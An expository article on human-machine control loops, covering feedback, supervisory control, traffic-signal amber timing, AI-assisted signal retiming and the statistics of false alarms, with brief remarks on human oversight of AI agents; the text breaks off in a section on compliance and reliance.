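# People in the control loop: how humans respond to machine signals, operate machines at a distance, and lose oversight

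## What a human-machine control loop is

A human-machine control loop is a cycle in which a machine gives a person a signal, the person acts on it, and the action changes what the machine measures next. Such loops exist in cockpits, power stations, cars and factories. Computers have taken over much of the moment-to-moment work in these places, often leaving people only to watch, respond and step in. Engineers and psychologists have studied these loops since the Second World War, mostly under the name human factors.

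A driver who brakes at a red warning lamp is part of a small but complete control loop. Suppose the lamp stands for overheated coolant. The *sensor* is a temperature probe in the cooling circuit. The *signal* is the lamp, which lights when the reading passes a limit the manufacturer chose. The *person* is the driver, who has to see the lamp, know what it means and decide what to do. Her *action* is to brake, pull over and switch off the engine. The *machine* is the car, whose engine then stops producing heat. The *return path* runs from the engine back to the driver as the coolant loses heat, the probe registers a lower temperature, and the lamp stays dark when she later turns the ignition back on. Without the return path, she would still have acted sensibly, but she would not learn whether it helped.

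### Feedback, gain and instability

The general term for this circular arrangement is *feedback*. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from an online control textbook, defines it as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that are connected so each influences the other. If the connections form a cycle, the loop is *closed*. An *open loop* sends commands without measuring their effect. *Introduction to Control Systems* gives the common example of an electric toaster, which runs for its set time whether or not the bread is burning, and illustrates a closed loop with a person steering a car, "assuming his or her eyes are open".

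A thermostat closes a control loop without a person in it. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, another textbook chapter, opens with an example in which the outside air stays at 50°F and the thermostat setting steps up from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65°F, shuts off, and starts again when the room has fallen slightly below. Hardware compares the reading with the goal. In the car, the driver makes that comparison in her head, against an unwritten goal such as getting home without wrecking the engine, and she may be looking at something else at the time. Her advantage over the thermostat is that she can look ahead. The textbook likens simple feedback control to driving in thick fog, where the driver sees only the road immediately in front of the car.

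What feedback buys is easiest to see with numbers, and the same chapter works them out for a cruise control. One degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 mph, and a road that climbs by 1% costs 5 mph. Write *r* for the desired speed, *y* for the actual speed, *u* for the throttle angle and *w* for the slope in percent. An open-loop controller sets the throttle once, from the desired speed alone:

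u = r/10, which gives y = r − 5w

At a setting of 65 mph, a 1% hill drags the car down to 60. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mph that is missing:

u = 10(r − y), which gives y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w

With this controller, the hill slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour. But the car runs slightly below the target speed even on the flat, at 64.4 mph, because the controller acts only when there is an error. *Gain* is the amount of correction per unit of error. The controller's gain of 10 and the car's gain of 10 multiply to a loop gain of 100, and the larger the loop gain, the smaller the remaining error.

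Corrections can't be made stronger without limit, because a real car and a real driver both take time to respond, which the arithmetic above leaves out. *Delay* is the time between a change in the machine and the arrival of the correction. A late correction fits a state that has already passed, and if it is also strong, it can push the system further off than it was. *Instability* is the condition in which corrections increase the error. For example, when a public-address amplifier is turned up too far, sound from the loudspeaker re-enters the microphone and is amplified again until the system squeals. Feedback also carries the sensor's noise into the system, as FBSwiki mentions, and this matters a good deal when a person is doing the correcting. A driver who stops at every flicker of a loose lamp, for example, is part of a closed loop that works badly because it responds to noise.

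### Four kinds of signal

Machine signals differ in what triggers them, and even more in what the machine can detect about a person's response.

| Signal | What triggers it | What the person decides | Does the machine sense the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed (a clock, a shift bell) | A set moment arrives | Whether to start or stop what is due | No. The clock runs on whatever anyone does |
| Coordinating (a traffic light) | A timer, or a detector that registers waiting cars | Whether to stop or go, given what others will do | Partly. A detector can register a car, but seldom whether its driver obeyed |
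| Reporting a state (a warning lamp) | A measured value crosses a limit | How serious the matter is and what to do | Indirectly. The sensor picks up the changed state, whatever changed it |
| Requesting an answer (a machine's question) | The machine reaches a point that it cannot or may not pass alone | Which answer to give, and whether they know enough to give one | Yes. The machine waits for the answer and acts on it |

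The rows are less clear-cut in practice. A seat-belt chime reports a state, but that state is whether the driver has responded, so the chime stops when she buckles the belt. The coolant lamp goes out when the engine cools, whether she stopped the car or ignored the lamp and happened to reach a long downhill stretch. Only the machine's question depends on the response itself, and even then the machine registers just a yes or a no, so a careless yes has the same effect as a careful one.

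### Control at a distance and control by supervision

*Teleoperation* is the control of a machine by a person at a distance, through a communication link. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of teaching slides on robotics, lists seven components. The operator has a display and a control device. The link connects them to the far end, which has a second control device, a sensor, an effector (the arm, wheel or rudder that does the work) and a power supply. A driver in a car needs no link and can feel the engine and smell hot coolant, while a distant operator gets only what the sensors pick up and the link carries.

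In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer closes the inner loop. The name comes from an analogy with a boss who gives her staff general directions and gets back a summary once they have worked out the details. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, give a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, the computer has its own sensors and effectors and acts on new information without asking. The broad definition also covers a computer that only translates, turning raw data into a readable display or a short command into many detailed ones, with no check on the result. Because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, the report notes, she may not know which kind she is using.

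Their simplest case is a lift operator who notices a passenger about to step in and presses "door open", which reverses the automatic closing. In larger systems the supervisor repeats five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from what happened. Small adjustments during monitoring get feedback almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons reach planning only after a long one. A supervisor can therefore make quick, competent adjustments without learning anything that improves later plans.

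### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on AI use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that includes a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three origins. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise an action; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. A person who does one of these jobs well may contribute nothing to the other two.

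Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting the cases by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process can produce no output without her contribution. She is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces its output by default but she can prevent or change it. In a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before each lane change but chooses its own route, the person inside is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. During emergency braking she is neither, because it is over before she could act, although she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

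Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit Sheridan and Verplank with the first scale of automation, published in 1978, which had ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. On a later scale of this type, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes within a set time. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind. They seem right, because if the person falls asleep, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

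Driving researchers define these terms differently. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, consider a driver in the loop when she physically controls the car and monitors the situation, on the loop when she only monitors, and out of the loop when she does not monitor, even if her hands are on the wheel. They found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, where leaving the controller out was simply an option the system offered.

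The two accounts conflict if the three terms are read as points on a single scale, because Baum and Laux use *in* and *on* to describe a position in a chain of causes, while Merat and colleagues use *out* to describe the condition of a person. It is clearest to keep all three terms and treat position and condition as separate questions. Someone is *in the loop* if each step waits for her to act, *on the loop* if the process runs by itself while she watches and can intervene, and *out of the loop* once she no longer knows enough to intervene well, whatever her position. A person can therefore be in the loop and out of it at once, like a passenger who confirms every lane change without looking up. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies Baum and Laux's scheme, concludes that a checkpoint passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

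### From gunners and pilots to computers

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the Second World War. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his help to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, in a letter quoted in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994). Wiener went on to work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor. A shell takes time to reach its height, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be. The predictor was meant to extrapolate that position from tracking data (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*), which was difficult because pilots swerve. To model their evasive manoeuvres, Wiener had a person in a darkened MIT classroom in 1942 steer one spot of light to chase another that moved automatically. According to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he failed. The idea that one theory could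 cover both the man and the machine survived, and in 1948 Wiener named it cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman.

Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of the field from 1940 to 1985 by one of its founders, describes a first phase, up to about 1955, that dealt with displays and controls. Sheridan recalls wartime cockpits and gun sights with displays that operators could not read and controls that small operators could not reach. Psychologists and physiologists measured eyesight, reach and the steps of each task, and some called the work "knobs and dials engineering".

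The second phase, which lasted until about 1970, covered the whole loop. Arnold Tustin in Britain had already described the operator of a tank gun in 1944 with the same kind of equations that engineers used for machines, and an American group did the same for aircraft three years later. According to Sheridan, the later models predicted a human operator's response with 95% accuracy. In 1965, Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that people adapt to whatever they control, so that person and machine together behave much the same from one machine to the next. A pilot, for example, handles a sluggish aircraft differently from a nimble one. Researchers therefore had to model the person and machine together. The equations worked for flying and tracking, where the task is well defined, but were of little use for medical diagnosis or managing investments.

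Computers brought the third phase, from 1970, in which the machine helps the person decide and carries out the decision. Sheridan describes the development in six stages, from a person doing the work by hand to one person supervising several distant processes, each with its own computer. The 1984 workshop report divides the field's history in the same way, but this is weak confirmation because Sheridan chaired the workshop, and he warns in his own essay that any one reviewer is biased by his experience. The report's contributors also admitted that they knew how to design good displays and stable loops but were "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person nominally directs what a computer controls.

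### Where a loop breaks

A loop can fail at any point, beginning with the signal, which may be wrong. A sensor measures conditions where it sits, which may not be the place that matters. One author of the thermostat chapter had new ovens installed against a wall with his thermostat on the other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the oven's heat reaches the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and he freezes in his study.

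An operator may miss a correct signal or misread it. Sheridan and Hennessy assume that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system at once, and Merat and colleagues list mode changes that the driver does not notice among the hazards of automated driving. As an example of misreading, a driver whose coolant lamp has flickered for years because of a bad contact will blame the bad contact on the day the engine overheats. As the workshop report says about trust, an operator's behaviour depends on how reliable she believes the system to be. The system's actual reliability affects her behaviour only by influencing that belief.

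A correct response can also come too late. Murphy's example is DarkStar, an American drone that crashed. The satellite link added a lag of seven seconds. The pilot's screen was a type made for engineers to diagnose faults afterwards, and the operator needed more time to stop what he was doing and understand the situation. Murphy judged that no expert could have taken over in time. A faster link would have removed only part of the delay.

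Last, a person can respond to a signal promptly but *without effect*. Engineers tell a story, which may well be folklore, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory whose supervisor had told him to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor later found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The thermometer was accurate and the worker had followed his instructions, but his control loop included only the tap and the thermometer, not the nitroglycerin.

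## Clocks and traffic lights: signals that time human action

A clock coordinates people without sensing them. Its bell strikes eight whether the market square is full or empty, so the clock is open loop with respect to the people who hear it. Because they all follow the same reference, a baker and a carter who have never met can both be at the market gate at eight without either knowing what the other is doing.

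Mumford (1934), in *Technics and Civilization*, looked for the origin of living by the clock in the monasteries of medieval Europe, where monks under a strict rule needed a way to remind the bell-ringer of the hour. Records of mechanical clocks begin in the thirteenth century, and by about 1345 people commonly divided the hour into sixty minutes. Mumford thought the clock, more than the steam engine, was "the key-machine of the modern industrial age", because it produces measured time, which people could use to coordinate their work. He also observed that people began to eat at times set by the clock, whether or not they were hungry. Hunger is a feedback signal because it depends on a state that eating changes, while a noon bell rings regardless of whether anyone needs to eat.

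*Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967), an essay on how English workers came to live by the clock, calls the older pattern *task-orientation*. People do what visibly needs doing and stop when it is done. Farmers bring in the harvest before the thunderstorm, and fishermen go out with the tide. Thompson borrows an example from the playwright J. M. Synge, who stayed on the Aran Islands off Ireland. The islanders told the time by the shadow of the door-post on the kitchen floor, which they could do only when the wind blew from the north and the south door could be open. On other days, the old woman who cooked for Synge often made his tea at three o'clock instead of six.

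This arrangement was awkward with hired labour, because an employer who paid by the day needed to know whether people had worked their hours, which a clock could not detect. Around 1700, the owner of the Crowley Iron Works appointed people to check. A Warden rang the bell at five in the morning, at the start and end of meals, and at eight in the evening. A Monitor kept a time-sheet for each day worker, to the minute, and deducted time spent smoking, singing, quarrelling and reading the news. Each worker still had to complete thirteen and a half hours a day after these deductions. The bell alone was an open loop, which the time-sheet closed by using the Monitor as the sensor and wages as the correction.

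Crowley also found that people could abuse the signal itself. His clerks had been arriving by whichever clock ran slow and going home by whichever ran fast, so he ordered that only the Monitor's clock should count and had the Warden keep the watch locked up. In the nineteenth century the masters did the cheating. A Dundee witness whom Thompson quotes recalled that masters put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry a watch because they could lose their jobs for it. Whoever sets a shared clock can cheat the people who follow it, unless someone has a second clock to compare it with.

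Thompson argued more broadly that factory discipline, with help from schools and preachers, taught working people to think of time as money. In his account, the first generation of factory workers learned the importance of time from their masters, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. Historians have disputed much of this. Glennie and Thrift (1996) responded to the essay in *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'*, and in a later book on timekeeping in England and Wales they argued that markets, church services and curfews had made clock time ordinary long before the factories. Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, objects that Thompson did not understand how pre-industrial societies reasoned about time. Thompson himself conceded that most English parishes probably had a church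 clock by 1600, and he declined to argue how far clocks had caused the change. These criticisms weaken the claim that the shift to clock time was late and sudden, but they do much less to weaken the account of Crowley's time-sheets, which rests on the firm's own rule book.

### From a timer to a detector

The simplest traffic lights run on a clock. Engineers count the traffic and write a plan with three main quantities: the *cycle* (the time for one full round of the lamps), the *split* (how the green time is shared between the directions) and the *offset* (how long after its neighbour a light turns green). Suppose the main road gets 45 seconds of green and the side street gets 25, each followed by four seconds of amber and one second of red in every direction. The cycle then lasts 80 seconds. At three in the morning, a driver on the side street may wait nearly a minute at a red light with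 no other car in sight. The controller repeats its plan until an engineer counts the traffic again and changes it. This is a control loop of a sort, in which each round may take years.

A *vehicle-actuated* signal has a detector, often a loop of wire under the road surface that registers the metal of a car above it. The main road keeps its green until a car arrives on the side street. The controller then ends the main green, once a set minimum has passed, and gives the side street a few seconds of green. Each further car extends that green, up to a maximum. The detector closes the control loop, because a driver's arrival changes the lamps, the lamps change what she does, and her departure clears the detector. The controller detects only whether a car is over the wire, so a driver who stops two metres short of it can wait a long time, and one who jumps the red may produce much the same detector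 reading as one who leaves on green.

*Adaptive* control goes further and adjusts cycle, split and offset to the measured traffic, usually at several junctions together. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, estimates in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that only 4 to 5% of American signals work this way, and the most widely used systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction to install. One much-studied method, *max-pressure* control, favours directions where cars are queuing before the junction and the road beyond it is clear. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026), most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one of the few field trials, researchers ran a controller inspired by the method at seven junctions in India and Indonesia and cut the delay on an approach by at most 12 to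 30%. The review calls for large, long-term trials before anyone relies on the simulated gains.

### Too close to stop, too far to clear

When any of these controllers ends a green, a car may be anywhere on the approach. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, who worked at General Motors, concluded in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (1960) that a driver who keeps to the speed limit often has no choice at that moment that is both lawful and safe.

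Take a car that approaches at speed *v*. Its driver needs a time *t* before she begins to brake, and then slows at a steady rate *a*. To stop at the line she needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

If she carries on at the same speed through an amber of length *T*, she covers *vT*. By the end of the amber the whole car has to be clear of the junction, so from this she must subtract *W*, the width of the junction plus the length of the car. She can therefore get through only if her distance from the line, when the amber begins, is no more than

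vT − W

If the first distance is longer than the second, there is a stretch of road between them where she can neither stop comfortably nor clear the junction without speeding. Gazis and colleagues named it the *dilemma zone*. It vanishes when the two distances are equal, which gives the shortest sufficient amber:

T = t + v/(2a) + W/v

The middle term is half the *v/a* seconds a car takes to brake from *v* to a standstill, because the amber has to last only as long as a car that does not brake needs to cover the same distance. That car travels at full speed, while the braking car averages half of it.

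At 20.1 metres per second, or 45 mph, with *t* at 1 second and *a* at 3.05 m/s², the first two terms come to 1 + 3.3, or about 4.3 seconds. For a junction 65 feet wide and a 15-foot car, the dimensions in the 1960 paper, *W* is 24.4 metres and the last term adds 1.2 seconds, for a total of 5.5. Cities can provide those 1.2 seconds as amber or as a moment of red in all directions. If a city gives 3 seconds of amber and no all-red time, a car can clear the junction only if it is within 36 metres when the amber starts, but it needs 86 metres to stop. The dilemma zone is therefore 50 metres long, and a driver at the speed limit takes two and a half seconds to cross it.

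The paper's own worked example for 45 mph also gives about 4.3 seconds, but the agreement is a coincidence. The paper's figure includes the clearance time, and it is that low because the example assumes drivers brake at half the acceleration of gravity, which the paper describes as a very hard stop. The rate of 3.05 m/s² is a little under a third of gravity, close to a value the paper describes as feasible but undesirable in normal driving.

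A lower speed limit doesn't always allow a shorter amber, because a slower car needs less distance to stop but takes longer to cross. With the dimensions above, the total reaches its minimum of 5 seconds at about 12 m/s (27 mph) and rises again at lower speeds. Because of its length, a lorry or bus takes longer than a car to clear the junction, even if it brakes equally well, so an amber that is just long enough for cars leaves a dilemma zone for lorries.

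### The second before the brakes

Here *t* is the *perception-reaction time*, the interval between the appearance of a signal and the start of the response. It includes the time a driver takes to notice the lamp, decide, and move a foot to the brake. Gazis and colleagues measured an average of 1.14 seconds for drivers facing an amber light. They also did their calculations with 0.75 seconds, which others often assumed as a minimum.

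A driver half expects an amber, since she knows that the green will end, though not when, and she knows what the lamp means. She takes longer to react to a child running out between parked cars, because she first has to recognise what she is looking at. At 20.1 m/s, each additional half-second adds about 10 metres of road before the brakes take effect. Even for an amber, a city that sets *t* at 1 second allows 0.14 seconds less than the average reaction time in the 1960 measurements. That shortfall puts the average driver nearly three metres inside a dilemma zone, unless she brakes harder than the formula assumes.

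The authors then timed real signals on roads around Detroit. For fifteen approaches, they list the actual amber and the calculated minimum, including clearance time. The amber was too short at fourteen of them, assuming the average reaction time and braking at a third of gravity, and at thirteen even with the 0.75-second reaction and the very hard stop. On Woodward Avenue at 11 Mile Road, where the speed limit was 45 mph, the amber lasted 3.44 seconds, but drivers needed 5.67. They had also heard of an amber of about 1.5 seconds in California, where the police had ticketed someone for being in the junction on red.

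Gazis and two colleagues later re-examined the driver's options using realistic figures for how vehicles move. They confirmed that the 1960 formula, applied at the speed limit, removes the dilemma. The practice that the Institute of Transportation Engineers recommended in 2020 still builds on that formula, according to *How long should a yellow light be*, an explainer by the consultancy Kittelson.

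### Bad timing or disobedience

Red-light running caused 113 deaths and 9,320 injuries in the Phoenix area between 2014 and 2020, according to the City of Phoenix's *Yellow Light Timing Field Study Final Report*. Violation counts include both drivers who could have stopped but chose not to and drivers who had no good option because the amber was short. These groups need different remedies, since fines may deter the first but cannot reduce the distance a driver needs to stop.

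Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008), in *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*, separated the effects of a longer amber and red-light cameras by studying six approaches to two junctions in Philadelphia where the changes came one at a time. The amber became about a second longer, and the cameras began operating several months later. The researchers counted violations before either change, several weeks after the first, and about a year after the second. They also counted violations at three junctions in a neighbouring state that had no cameras and kept their old timing, to detect any general change in how people drove.

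The longer amber cut violations by 36%, and the cameras then cut the remainder by 96%. Of every hundred original violations, the longer amber therefore removed 36 and the cameras about 61, leaving two or three. Most of the drivers deterred by the cameras must have been able to stop, since they did so once a fine was likely. The effect of the longer amber is harder to interpret. Some of the drivers it affected were surely in the dilemma zone, but the extra second also made crossing legal for drivers who could have stopped and chose not to. Bad timing probably accounted for up to a third of the violations at these junctions, and choice for most of the rest.

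Two junctions are a small sample, and the second result is unusually large. Government Technology cites a review of international studies in which cameras generally reduced violations by 40 to 50%. The order of the steps may explain part of the gap. If the cameras had come first and had not affected the 36% of violations that the other step removed, violations would have fallen by 61%, which is much closer to the usual range.

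The standard objection to longer ambers is that drivers will learn to treat them as extra green. The counts after the first step in Philadelphia came within weeks, perhaps too soon for such learning to appear, and by the later count the cameras were running. An older study, *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, found no support for the objection in observations at five junctions with three different speed limits. Kittelson regards the literature as unsettled and notes that a long amber also reduces the number of cars a junction can handle. Bonneson and Zimmerman (2004), of the Texas Transportation Institute, advise lengthening the ambers that are shorter than the recommended value, because the same retiming work prevents the most violations there. This avoids most of the dispute. A city that installs cameras before checking its ambers against that value will fine some drivers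 for violations caused by its own timing mistake.

### Signals timed with AI

Boston has used AI to retime its signals since 2024, through a Google programme called Green Light. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, formerly the city's Chief of Streets, describes the procedure in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Google's software has no connection to the signal, so it works out the current sequence from the movements of phones in passing cars. It then looks for small changes that would reduce waiting, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. A city engineer reviews each proposal and decides whether to make the change. Within a few weeks the software reports how traffic responded and recommends keeping the change or undoing it. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) reports that one light gained seven seconds of green.

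Green Light's AI speeds up the slow outer loop in which engineers revise the signal plan, but the lamps still follow that plan, so this is not adaptive control in the sense above. The engineers' review is useful because the software sometimes gets the sequence wrong at complicated junctions and does not weigh drivers' time against that of pedestrians outside a railway station.

Boston brought in INRIX, a traffic-data company, to evaluate the changes, so the best figures do not depend on Google's own measurements. The city's press release, *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, reports that delay at newly retimed junctions fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%. At one of the best sites, in Charlestown, delay fell by 24%. The release covers an expansion to 114 junctions, which Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with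 AI has expanded* (2025) dates to May 2025.

These gains are respectable, but the evidence for them is weaker than the Philadelphia study's. The press release mentions no comparison junctions, and Green Light looks for places with heavy congestion. A junction chosen in a bad month will often improve somewhat on its own. According to Franklin-Hodge, by the time Boston had applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signals, it had reversed the changes at about a third of those locations because they brought no improvement or did harm. Engineers had reviewed and approved each change. They could catch a misread sequence or a timing that put pedestrians at a disadvantage, but only measurement afterwards showed whether traffic moved better. Futurism reports that Seattle also had to undo a change Google had recommended. The programme has still kept growing, and in the summer of 2026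 Vancouver became one of about 20 participating cities, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

Other systems put the AI in the inner loop. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) describes a controller, in use at one junction since August 2025, that tracks cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians in three dimensions. It simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a list of permitted plans. Time spent at the junction fell by about 30%, though it is unclear from the department's summary who measured this. A controller that follows every approaching car could in principle hold the green until nobody is in the dilemma zone, which no fixed timer can do.

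Drivers face the same task at all of these junctions. They see three lamps, need about a second to react, and at 45 mph take some 86 metres to stop. A controller that better times the end of the green must still give them the same 4.3 seconds of amber.

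## Warning lights and alarms

A driver may keep a car for ten years without once seeing its coolant lamp come on for a good reason. Most warnings signal rare events, and people are bad at watching for rare events. The Royal Air Force had this problem with its radar operators in the Second World War and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study it. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his experiment, now known as the clock test. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and they had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once.

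Accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half-hour of the watch and then declined more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. A telephone call in the middle of the watch raised performance again, so tired eyes cannot be the whole explanation.

A machine can monitor a dial for years without any such decline. The operator then no longer has to spot the fault, but she has to decide how far to trust a warning light or buzzer. That depends on how well the machine distinguishes a fault from a normal state, how readily its designer set it to go off, and how rare the fault is.

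### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly for radar, separates the first two of these. With the coolant probe, readings from healthy engines scatter around one average, and readings from failing engines scatter around a higher one. The ranges overlap, because a healthy engine on a mountain road in August may run hotter than one that has just started to leak. The designer must choose a *threshold*, the reading above which the lamp lights. If the engine is failing, a lit lamp is a *hit* and a dark one a *miss*. If the engine is healthy, a lit lamp is a *false alarm* and a dark one a *correct rejection*.

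*Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the scatter. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, it can be worked out from two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here *H* is the share of faults that set off the alarm, and *F* is the share of normal cases that do. The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A better probe raises d′, whereas moving the threshold trades missed faults for false alarms, or the reverse, without changing d′.

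In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested two alert thresholds on student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. An automatic alert, which the pilots knew was imperfect, warned of any aircraft it predicted would pass within three miles. Each run lasted about 14 minutes and included 80 aircraft, 46 of which were actually on course to come that close.

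| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that set off the alert (hits) | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Conflicts without an alert (misses) | 10 of 46 | 4 of 46 |
| Harmless aircraft that set it off (false alarms) | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Share of alerts that were real | 78% | 72% |
| Share of silences that hid a conflict | 29% | 18% |

The formula gives 0.77 − (−0.55), or about 1.3, for the higher threshold and about 1.4 for the lower one, so the two alerts were nearly equal in sensitivity. The designers had lowered the threshold by roughly half a standard deviation, which removed six misses and added six false alarms.

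### Why designers choose false alarms

An even exchange of this kind looks attractive to anyone who fears misses. Suppose that the lamp's designer reckons the cost of a needless stop as *C*<sub>false</sub> and the cost of a missed fault as *C*<sub>miss</sub>. If the chance of a fault, given the present reading, is *P*, then silence has an expected cost of *P* × *C*<sub>miss</sub> and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>. The lamp should light when the first is larger, which means when

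P > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

If a ruined engine costs 200 times as much as a needless stop at the roadside, the warning lamp should light whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 201. Warnings that barely cross this threshold will be false 200 times out of 201, even though the designer has set it correctly. The designer may also have an incentive to set the threshold even lower, because customers blame the manufacturer for a ruined engine but pay for needless stops themselves.

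Giving drivers enough time to react also leads to more unnecessary warnings. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings for cars, Jones explains that an earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but also makes it more likely that the hazard will disappear by itself. If the car ahead brakes and then turns off the road, an early warning about it was unnecessary even though the sensor measured everything correctly.

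However, the formula counts every false alarm as a fixed loss of a few minutes and leaves out the chance that the driver will take the next warning less seriously. An alarm that catches more faults helps only if people keep responding to it, and Wickens and Colcombe point out that designers do not always realise how far false alarms can lead people to ignore the device altogether.

### When the fault is rare

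The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the *base rate*, the frequency of the event the alarm is meant to signal. Consider an excellent alarm that catches 99% of faults and sounds in only 1% of normal checks. Its d′ is about 4.7, far above that of the cockpit alert. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 10,000.

In a million checks there are then 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. There are also 999,900 normal checks, and 1% of those produce 9,999 false alarms. The operator hears 10,098 alarms in all, and the real ones make up

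99 / 10,098 ≈ 0.98%

So about one alarm in a hundred is real. To make half of them real without missing any more real dangers, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies whenever people are asked to check for a rare danger, including when an AI agent requests their approval.

By 1997, cheap radar and good software had produced sensitive collision-warning systems for cars. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued that only a small proportion of the warnings would signal a real collision, because drivers are so seldom about to crash. Getty, Swets and colleagues had made the same argument about automatic detectors in general, even very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds, in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995). According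 to Wickens and Colcombe, more than half of the alarms from some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts are false.

An alarm that is right about 1% of the time is still informative if the chance of a fault was only 1 in 10,000 before it sounded. It justifies a look at the gauge, but hardly an emergency shutdown. Such an alarm becomes a problem when operators can only respond fully or not at all.

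### How people adapt

In *Cry Wolf* (1983), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how a false alarm makes later warnings less credible. After he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled it, they showed less fear when he announced another. Alarm researchers now call this the cry-wolf effect and measure it by what people do. Getty and colleagues found in the laboratory that people respond more slowly to warnings when a smaller share of them is real.

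In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms of differing reliability and counted how often they responded. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, a habit known as *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

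Matching is usually a poor strategy. If three alarms in four are real and nothing distinguishes them, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. One who responds to a random three in four is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the real alarms. With the 1% alarm from the last calculation, an operator who matched would respond to one alarm in 100. The machine would catch 99 faults in 100, but together they would deal with only about 1% of the faults. This example stretches the finding well beyond laboratory conditions, and a real operator who can check a second instrument will do better, but it shows that how well a detector works is a poor guide to how well the machine and operator work together.

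If the student pilots had matched probabilities perfectly, they would have acted on 61% of the conflicts with the higher threshold and 66% with the lower, so the lower threshold would have been better despite its extra false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe also concluded this and defended a ratio of four false alarms to each miss. With the lower threshold, their pilots complied less with the alert but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the cursor better. However, more than half of the aircraft in this experiment were on a conflict course. If only one in a thousand had been, perfect matching would have worked slightly better with the higher threshold, and pilots who matched would have acted on fewer than one conflict in 400 with either setting. The result therefore does not justify false alarms in cockpits where conflicts are rare.

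### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineer at Ben-Gurion University, drew a distinction that explains why the pilots flew better with an alert that gave more false alarms. *Compliance* is acting when a warning sounds, and *reliance* is refraining from action while it is silent. When an alert seldom misses, a pilot can leave the traffic display alone while the alert is silent and give more attention to flying.

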